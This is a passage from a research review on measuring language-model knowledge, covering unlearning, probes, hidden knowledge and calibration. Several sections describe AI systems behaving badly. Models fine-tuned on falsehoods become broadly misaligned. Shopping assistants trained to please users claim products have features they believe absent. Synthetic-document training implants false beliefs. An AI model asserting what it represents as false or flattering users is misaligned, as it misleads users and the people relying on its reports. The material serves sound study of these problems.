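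When scored by the answer's probability, cloze prompts can reveal more knowledge than other formats, the reverse of the impression given by *Deep Ignorance*. Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, rewrote TOFU's questions about invented authors in five other formats. After unlearning, Llama-2-7B did much worse on the original questions. On cloze prompts, scored by the probability of the missing words, its score stayed closer to its level before unlearning and well above that of a model that had never read about the authors.

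The unlearning used the original question format, so it may have suppressed answers mainly in that format. Filtering does not have this problem, because the model never learns the facts in any format. But Joshi and colleagues scored replies to the original questions by their overlap with the expected text instead of by probability, so the sizes of the two drops cannot be compared directly. The cloze probabilities were also all below 2%.

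O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could replace the ranking with a comparison of margins. For a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $b$, the effect of filtering on the margin is

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{unfiltered}}(a \mid q)}{P_{\text{unfiltered}}(b \mid q)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{filtered}}(a \mid q)}{P_{\text{filtered}}(b \mid q)}.$$

Suppose someone filtered geology out of the training data and asked about the Earth's core. The unfiltered model gives "iron" a log-probability of −1.0 and "magma" −3.0, while the filtered model gives them −4.0 and −4.5. Both models rank "iron" above "magma", so if the other options score lower still, a count of right answers shows no difference. The margin falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so "iron" goes from being 7.4 times as likely as "magma" to 1.6 times. The log-probability of "iron" alone fell by 3.0, but that of "magma" fell by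 1.5, so half of the drop for "iron" could reflect general unfamiliarity with geological words.

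## Training a model to assert false facts

Besides filtering a fact out of a model's training data, researchers can train a model that has already learned the fact to state a false version of it. If the training works, the model gives the false answer when asked, so its answers no longer reveal whether it has adopted the new version or still represents the old one. Comparing the cloze probabilities of the two versions might reveal this.

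Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues made this comparison in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) to explain a side effect of fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it misaligned, meaning it also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect, and that it was strongest in models that still represented the truth.

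### How much of the true fact survives

The researchers started with 20 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and kept the 12 that their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, clearly represented as true. For each fact, they had the model answer questions that did not assume either version of events. One question was whether a phone plan's EU roaming applies on a trip from London to Paris.

The researchers collected two sets of false answers. For the "instructed-false" set, a prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always basing its answers on one false claim, such as that Remain had won. For the "immersive-false" set, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. Control sets used the same questions with true answers. The researchers discarded false answers that hinted at the truth. They also removed the prompts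 before fine-tuning, so the model trained only on questions and answers.

They then measured what they call the surviving belief in the true fact. This is a margin, but it subtracts scores from a truthfulness probe instead of log-probabilities. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states and gives a higher score to statements that the model seems to represent as true. With $s$ for the probe's score,

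$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{false}})}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{control}})}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts, which makes results for different facts comparable. Suppose the average score is 1.8 for statements that Leave won and 0.6 for statements that Remain won, and the standard deviation is 0.8. The surviving belief is then (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 1.5. A negative value would mean that the false statements scored higher than the true ones.

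Every model trained on false answers asserted the falsehood in reply to new questions, so counting false answers could not have distinguished the models. Their surviving beliefs differed, and among the instructed-false models, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Models trained on the true versions gave misaligned answers at the original rate. The model trained on the Pluto fact was an exception to the pattern, since it was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.

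The immersive-false models were less misaligned than the instructed-false ones on 11 of the 12 facts, and most had a surviving belief below zero. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert something it still represents as false.

This supports comparing the true version with the false one, but it does not show that a cloze prompt would have worked as well. Fine-tuning directly raised the probability of the false answers, so comparing log-probabilities might have favoured the falsehood in all the models.

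### Other explanations for the correlation

Before training, the model believes some facts more firmly than others. A firmly held fact may be harder to overwrite, so more of the belief would survive training. Learning to deny it may also mean learning a more blatant lie. The strength of the original belief could then cause both the surviving belief and the misalignment.

Comparing the two kinds of false data avoids this problem because the fact stays the same, but the wording still differs. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to be wrong, and some of that compliance may have carried over into the text. When the researchers measured eight character traits in the original model's internal states as it processed the data, only sycophancy was clearly higher for the instructed-false version on all seven facts they checked. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect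 of the framing from the misalignment. For the same increase in surviving belief, misalignment also rose less in the immersive-false models, so surviving belief cannot be the only cause.

General damage to the model is a less likely explanation. The researchers tested for it on two facts, and general knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. Instruction-following scores did fall, by five to eight points compared with the true controls. The sample is also small. With only 12 facts, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.93.

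A separate experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues complicates the interpretation of the probe. They trained models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Trivia answers put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the lowest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest.

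The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with the true answer and five wrong ones, one from each level, and averaged the probability of each option's letter over several orderings of the options. The less probability the original model assigned to the kind of answer it was later trained to give, relative to the correct answer, the more misaligned it became.

After training, the models wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the true option more probability than the wrong ones. But the more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe separated them from the truth. The most misaligned models had the smallest gap on the probe in this experiment, but the largest when the researchers changed single facts. The paper treats both patterns as "internal inconsistency", a disagreement between what a model writes and what other measures indicate. That may be right,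 but it means a large gap on the probe does not always go with more misalignment.

### Which wrong answers to compare with

The preference for the true option is also weaker evidence than it seems, because five wrong options share the remaining probability. If the true option has a probability of 0.30 and each wrong one has 0.14, the true option is the most probable, but the model still gives 70% of its probability to wrong answers.

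In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error, and he tested which solution the models preferred.

Suppose the training text gives 7 × 8 as 56 half the time and as 48, 54, 63 or 64 the other half. A model that has learned how often answers are wrong, but cannot predict which error will appear, gives 56 a probability of 0.50 and each error 0.125. Comparing 56 with a single error suggests a strong preference for correct answers, but the model gives the four errors together the same probability as 56.

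| Wrong answers in the comparison | Their total probability | Share of the correct answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 only | 0.125 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 48, 54, 63 and 64 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.00 |

If the error had always been 54, the model would have given 54 a probability of 0.50, and the margin would have been zero in both rows. With $N$ equally likely errors, the margin over any one of them is $\log N$, so it grows with the number of possible errors even though the probability of the correct answer stays the same.

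Krestnikov therefore listed every error that his generator could have produced for each problem, 12 on average. He then divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and all these errors. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The table gives the results as percentages. "Pairs won" is how often the correct solution had a higher length-normalised log-probability than the one error in the training text. In the last column, the errors in the training text all followed one false rule for each type of problem.

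| Parameters | Pairs won, one error | Share, one error | Share, all possible errors | Share, consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

For the largest model, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability when compared with one error and 59.0% when compared with all the errors. For the smaller models, the choice of wrong answers determines whether the correct solution gets more than 50%, and so whether they seem to prefer the truth.

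Adding every possible error to the comparison makes small models look worse than they are, because they spread probability over many strings. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on similar problems without any errors, the correct answer still had only 64.1% of the probability shared between it and about 17 errors that the model had never seen.

He also varied the number of false rules. When he used two rules instead of one, the share of pairs won rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the first version of the paper, he had used the rise in pairs won as his main evidence that models favour truth because scattered errors are harder to compress. He withdrew that argument when the fuller comparison showed no gain.

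The two comparisons gave opposite results for a model with 474 million parameters trained on errors with a pattern it could learn. The correct solution had a share of 65.1% against the error that the pattern produced, but only 43.4% against all possible errors.

This problem affects the two parts of *Knowingly Wrong* differently. Each single-fact model learned one false claim, so comparing that claim's probability with the true claim's is reasonable. For the models trained on wrong mathematics, many wrong numbers were possible, and the true answer could be more probable than any one of them but less probable than all of them combined.

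The last column of the table also suggests why a single false claim can be easy to teach. These models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. They preferred the true solution in slightly under 50% of pairs, mostly because the false solutions were shorter. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the training examples, the models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when it appeared in 80%, they preferred it in 90% of pairs. The models are tiny and were trained on formal mathematics, so these percentages may not hold for large models trained on ordinary text.

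### When claims change more than beliefs

A model can also start making false claims without being trained on false facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. In each test, a user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the product had it, information that it didn't, or neither. The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

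| Assistant's information | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

To estimate the assistant's belief, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of the first token of the answer. They then computed a "Bullshit Index" from the correlation between this belief $p$ and the claim $y$, which is 1 if the assistant asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

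$$\text{index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

The index is close to 0 for an assistant that always says what it believes or systematically says the opposite, and 1 for an assistant whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs. It rose by 0.285 after training, and positive claims became much more common even where the measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistants had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

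The index alone cannot establish that, because a correlation also weakens if the beliefs become noisier. The multiple-choice beliefs might also have changed less simply because the training rewarded conversational replies, which may have had less effect on choosing a letter from a list. The same could be true in *Knowingly Wrong*, which trained models to write false sentences but tested them with lettered options.

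### False sentences before the prompt

The probability of a true answer can fall sharply without any training. Kassner and Schütze showed this for BERT by putting one misleading word before a prompt. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with complete sentences in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They had Llama-3-8B complete facts about the languages people speak after other sentences of the same kind. The log-probability of the correct answer's first token was 1.52 lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, making the token 4.55 times less likely.

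The baseline is a context of true sentences, not an empty one, so part of the gap may come from those sentences making the correct answer more likely. Either way, the model had not lost the fact, because its parameters were the same in both conditions.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in ordinary text, and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict text better by keeping track of which kind it is reading. They tested this by training small models on pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false. The models first memorised the facts, and only later learned to give a memorised answer less probability after a false sentence.

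In Llama-3-8B, the researchers also took the average difference between the internal states for true and false sentences and added it to the model's states at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again, even after false sentences. The fact was still available, but the context had made the model less likely to state it.

Fine-tuning on falsehoods could have a similar effect if the model learns to give false answers in general. Facts that the training never mentioned can serve as a control. Suppose the log-probability of "Leave" as the winner of the referendum falls by 4.0 after training on the Brexit falsehood, while the log-probabilities of correct answers about unrelated subjects fall by 1.5 on average. Only 2.5 of the fall would be specific to Brexit, and the other 1.5 suggests a general tendency to give false answers.

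### Testing implanted beliefs

A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, can also make a false answer probable without changing the model's parameters. Researchers who want to implant a false belief therefore need tests that can distinguish a model that believes the claim from one that is only pretending to.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tens of thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, such as articles recommending 450°F for baking cakes. They then fine-tuned another model on these documents to implant the claim. They tested the fine-tuned model with two multiple-choice tests, an open question, and a harder test in which the model sees both the true and false versions and has to work out which is true.

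The tests could give different results for the same model. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. When the researchers showed it both laws, it recognised the inverse square law as the real one. A cloze prompt would probably have given the same result as the physics problem, because neither shows the model the true law.

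In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared training on synthetic documents with system prompts and with AlphaEdit, a model editor. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors. Both the synthetic documents and the system prompts made the model use most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to.

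The difference between training on documents and prompting appeared when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model kept most of its false answers, while the prompted model dropped many of them. The results were similar when a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Even the document-trained model often stopped asserting the most obviously false claims when challenged.

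Standard truthfulness probes did not detect this difference. In both the prompted model and the document-trained model, they classified most of the false statements as true and the corresponding true statements as false. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Even if a probe separates the two, this does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe may respond to some other property of the training text. For example, the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

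These results suggest another way to read the low surviving beliefs in *Knowingly Wrong*. If a system prompt can reverse a truthfulness probe without changing what the model stores, immersive-false training might do the same by teaching the model to keep to a story. It would help to tell those models that their training had included something false, and then repeat the measurement. A model that had adopted the false fact should still have a surviving belief below zero, while one that was only keeping to the story should return to the truth.

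## Facts a model holds but does not say

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured surviving belief with a truthfulness probe, which reads a model's internal states instead of its output. Such a probe is useful only if the internal states contain something that the output probabilities miss. Researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when they can read facts better from its internal states than from its outputs. If hidden knowledge is common, a low answer probability is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, and training could lower the probability without removing the fact.

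### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge in a way that lets researchers compare probabilities and probes on the same scale. Whether a model writes the right answer depends partly on how the system picks its tokens, so they looked at rankings instead. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, including different wordings, and $B$ the plausible wrong ones. For any score $s$, knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

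$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[s(q, a) > s(q, b)\right].$$

If $s$ is the log-probability, $K$ is the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers with a positive margin, meaning the correct answer is more probable. A $K$ of 1 counts as perfect knowledge of the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues compared four scores. Three come from the model's output: the probability of the answer, that probability normalised for length, and the probability of "correct" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. The fourth comes from a linear probe that they trained to recognise correct answers.

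The table shows how Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Model's judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
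| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8, or 0.375. By the model's judgement, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie does not count as a correct ranking. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

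The probe still gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. This does not affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### The gap in three models

The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model mark them. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions on average, and in those cases they added it.

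The probe had a higher average $K$ than any output score for every combination of model and relation. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, so if that score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

The model's own judgement was always the best output score, so the gap between the probe and the answer probability was even larger. A researcher can therefore recover part of what answer probability misses by asking the model to check an answer instead of producing one.

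In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so most of these answers probably had even lower probabilities. A cloze score would have classed them as unknown. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the answer had appeared and that the answer's probability was below 0.01.

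Luck probably does not explain most of these cases. The counts in the paper imply an average of more than 200 different answers for each question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller than the 40% gap might suggest. When the models took the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one that the probe ranked first raised it to 23.7%. When the reference answer was added to the sampled answers wherever it was missing, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time. Many correct answers that the probe could recognise were thus unavailable to it, because the models never generated them.

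### Does the probe add knowledge of its own?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled examples, so some of the knowledge could be in the probe rather than the model, just as optimised prompts can contain facts that BERT had never stored. To guard against this, they used 2,000 training questions that did not overlap with the test questions. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question, so the linear classifier can't have memorised whom the people in the test married. Halving the training set hardly changed the results.

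The classifier could still have learned general patterns. In the bus example, the word "Volvo" appears in the question, so a classifier that favoured companies named in the question would rank both correct answers first without any information about buses. The researchers removed questions that contained the complete correct answer, but "Volvo Buses" passed this filter.

The probe may also have learned about style from its training examples. The correct answers came from taking the model's most probable token at each step, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been oddly written, and the probe could have learned to prefer tidy names. That would favor the reference answers the researchers added, which are always tidy.

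A probe's accuracy may come partly from visible cues in the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models write free answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text predicted correctness on new kinds of question at least as well as probes did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether probes rely on such cues by comparing a probe on a model's own states with probes on other models that read the same questions and answers. If another model's states predict correctness equally well, the signal may come from the text. But the other model may know the same facts, so equal accuracy would not prove that the first model lacks them.

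Invented facts would allow a stricter test. Ye and colleagues point out that studies of outputs and of internal states rarely check what the model saw in training. Researchers could train one model on text that includes made-up marriages and another on the same text without them, then fit a probe to each. The second model's probe should rank the spouses no better than chance, and any excess would measure what the probe contributes.

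Villuri and colleagues also object that most of the supposedly hidden information is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. The margin between "yes" and "no" in the output did almost as well, at 0.89. The margin was higher for valid conclusions but favored "yes" for invalid ones too, so the written answer never changed. Requiring a larger margin to count an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe beat the margin by less than 0.01.

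This explains why written answers can conceal so much, but it doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. If a bias raises the scores of all answers to a question equally, it doesn't change their order, so it has no effect on $K$. The tasks also differ. Villuri and colleagues supplied the premises, so their models did not have to recall anything.

One result supports the use of probes by showing that training a probe does not automatically produce a signal when the model has not worked out the answer. In a task about following directions on a grid, the probe scored only 0.58 when the routes were too long for the model to track.

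The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore good, but the 40% figure is less certain. It combines what the models stored with any general patterns the probe learned. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording per question, although their definition of knowledge averages over paraphrases.

### Post-training can change answers without adding facts

If internal states and outputs can disagree, training might change the output while the information inside the model stays available. Laubrock (*Represented but misread*, 2026) looked for this effect in six base models, which had only been pretrained, and their post-trained versions. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The models had to say whether each statement was true or false.

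Laubrock measured how well the margin between "True" and "False" separated true statements from false ones, and did the same for probes trained on each model's internal states. The measure is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the area under the ROC curve and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Zero means guessing, a negative value means that false statements tend to look truer than true ones, and 4.54 is the highest possible value with this many statements.

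| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In the base version of Apertus, a true statement had the higher margin in only 27% of comparisons with a false one. After post-training, it did in practically all of them. The probe was already at its maximum beforehand. (The two Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" at most a quarter of their probability, so their answer scores are less reliable.)

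Before post-training, OLMo 2 and Apertus classified the same statements without "not" almost perfectly, so they already contained the geographical facts. They failed on negation, as BERT did when it gave "fly" a high probability after "Birds cannot". Laubrock trained another probe on the simple statements and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models it got them backwards, apparently because it responded to whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Someone who saw only that the correct answers had become more probable could have wrongly concluded that post-training had taught the models where Bokaro is.

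Results for statements about other kinds of fact support this reading. For these statements, the base models' answers were already close to the probes, and post-training changed little. For OLMo 2, the answers went from 1.79 to 1.84 and the probe from 2.15 to 2.05. Post-training helped where the answers fell short of what the internal states contained but did not supply missing facts.

The information was available before and after post-training, but post-training partly changed its form. A probe already at its maximum score cannot show an improvement, and Laubrock fitted a new probe to each model, so it could adapt to a change in how the model represented the statements. Copying internal states between models, a form of the activation patching used in causal tracing, revealed such a change. In OLMo 2, copying the states at the words of the statement from a post-trained version into the base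 version, at layer 12 of 32, gave the base version 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same kind of exchange transferred at most 23% at any layer.

Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models' answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average. Prompt wording changed many individual results, so this decline holds only for the average.

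Laubrock also fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of this task taken from news articles. Adding the examples raised $d'$ for the model's answers on other news articles from −0.30 to 4.28, but lowered it on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, which is worse than guessing. The features that mark AI-written news apparently don't mark AI-written chat. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little.

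### Changing the answer during a single run

In Laubrock's comparisons, training changed the parameters, so it could have altered what the model stored as well as how it answered. Researchers can rule this out by changing the model's internal states during one run and leaving the parameters alone. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions such as which continent Kenya is in.

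They paired each country with one from another continent, for example Kenya with China. They took the difference between the model's internal states for the two countries at the end of the question, then removed the part that represented the continents. The remaining direction indicated which country the question was about. They then either deleted this direction, which moved the state to the midpoint between the two countries, or reversed it, which moved the state to the other country's side.

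Wei and colleagues measured effects on two quantities. The first was the margin between the length-normalised log-probabilities of the correct continent and the other country's continent. The second was a measure of the continent in the model's last layer, based on how close the internal state was to typical states for each continent. They subtracted the largest effect among eight random changes of the same size.

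| Change at layer 32 | Loss of margin | 95% interval | Loss in the continent measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the direction | 2.4 | 1.7 to 3.0 | 1,103 | −62 to 2,134 |
| Reverse the direction | 7.2 | 5.4 to 8.6 | 6,271 | 3,408 to 8,771 |

Deletion clearly reduced the margin, cutting the per-token probability ratio by a factor of about 11. Its effect on the continent measure was not clearly different from zero. This does not prove that the measured fact was unaffected, because the estimate is positive, most of the interval lies above zero, and there were only 24 pairs of countries. Reversal changed both measures.

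The parameters never changed, so the stored fact was still intact, as it was when Ravfogel and colleagues put false sentences before a prompt. After deletion, the correct continent remained more probable than the other continent in all 96 questions, but after reversal the other continent became more probable in 15 of them.

### Calibration

Even if post-training leaves the order of a model's answers unchanged, it can change how confident the probabilities are. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers to which a model gives a probability of 70%, 70% should be correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

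$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share correct}_g - \text{average confidence}_g\right|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 at 30%, of which 30 are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Good calibration is not enough to make a score useful. A model that is right half of the time and always reports 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

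The answer to an open question can be worded in several ways, and the model's probability is split among them. The probability of a single wording is therefore the wrong number to calibrate. Researchers instead add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, or score a choice such as "True" or "False".

Post-training can disturb calibration by making probabilities more extreme. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives its choice 70%, and is right 70% of the time. The log-odds of its choice are the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.30, or 0.85. If post-training triples all log-odds, those of its choice become 2.54 and the probability rises to 93%, but the model makes the same choices and is still right 70% of the time.

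The probability shifts would be misleading in this case. Where the model had chosen correctly, the log-probability of the correct answer would rise by 0.28. Where it had chosen wrongly, the probability of the correct answer would fall from 30% to 7%, a log-probability shift of −1.41. The model would seem to have forgotten the facts it got wrong, although only the scale had changed. The margins would triple but keep their signs, so $K$ would stay the same.

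Laubrock found a change of this kind in answers to questions about who wrote a text. Among texts of the same type, the log-odds of the answers had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. The two groups also responded differently when told what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should increase the log-odds by log 16, or 2.77. The log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models, but by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. The overreaction depended on the prompt's wording, and for Gemma 3 4B it roughly halved when the prompt named the human share first.

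*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined how ordinary fine-tuning affects the link between a model's confidence and the quality of its output. It covers six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 confidence scores, including the average log-probability per token. Fine-tuning weakened the link in 112 of the 216 combinations, significantly in 43, and strengthened it in the other 104, significantly in 47. The model's state before fine-tuning did not predict which would happen.

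In one example, a model gave the correct answer that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the false answer that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. The paper attributes such changes partly to how closely an answer resembles the training text. Fine-tuning a model on documents about a subject could therefore raise its confidence in any answer written in a similar style, true or false.

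These results concern how well confidence ranks answers, not whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The prediction-rejection ratio measures how much the average quality of the answers improves when the least confident ones are discarded first. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Tripling the log-odds of every choice between two answers would not change the ratio, so the results point to something beyond a change of scale.

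### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is simpler, but the model generates that number as text, and it may have little to do with the probabilities of its answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. On the PopQA dataset, the expected calibration errors were 0.49 and 0.57, which means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 49 and 57 percentage points.

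Zhao and colleagues also replaced wrong answers with the true ones before asking the models to rate their confidence. In some cases the models rated the true answer much lower than their own mistake. The inflated ratings depended mainly on a few components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of these reduced the rating errors to as little as 0.11 in one model and 0.02 in the other. This changed only the ratings, because the models had already given their answers.

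Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, compared stated confidence with answer probability. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions and defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. They asked each model to estimate its accuracy before answering. Across models and subjects, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy averaged 0.04. After they trained the models to predict their accuracy, the correlation was 0.73.

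The two figures measure different things. The untrained models wrote their estimates as text, while a linear probe read the trained models' estimates from their internal states. The training also changed the models themselves, and the changed versions could no longer answer the questions. The result shows that models can learn to predict their accuracy, but it doesn't show that they learned to state it in words or how much a probe could have read without the training.

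What the models learned also depended on the subject. On questions close to the training data, the trained estimate followed accuracy. On more distant topics, it followed how consistently the model would choose the same option, which Yax and colleagues measure as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of their probabilities, a measure of how evenly the model spreads them. Suppose a model gives a wrong option 97% and the other three options 1% each. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. For one model tested on unfamiliar medical topics, the trained estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

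A model trained to assert that Remain won the Brexit referendum would presumably choose "Remain" almost every time. A confidence estimate based on the consistency of its answers would then be high for the false answer, even if a truthfulness probe still ranked the true one higher.
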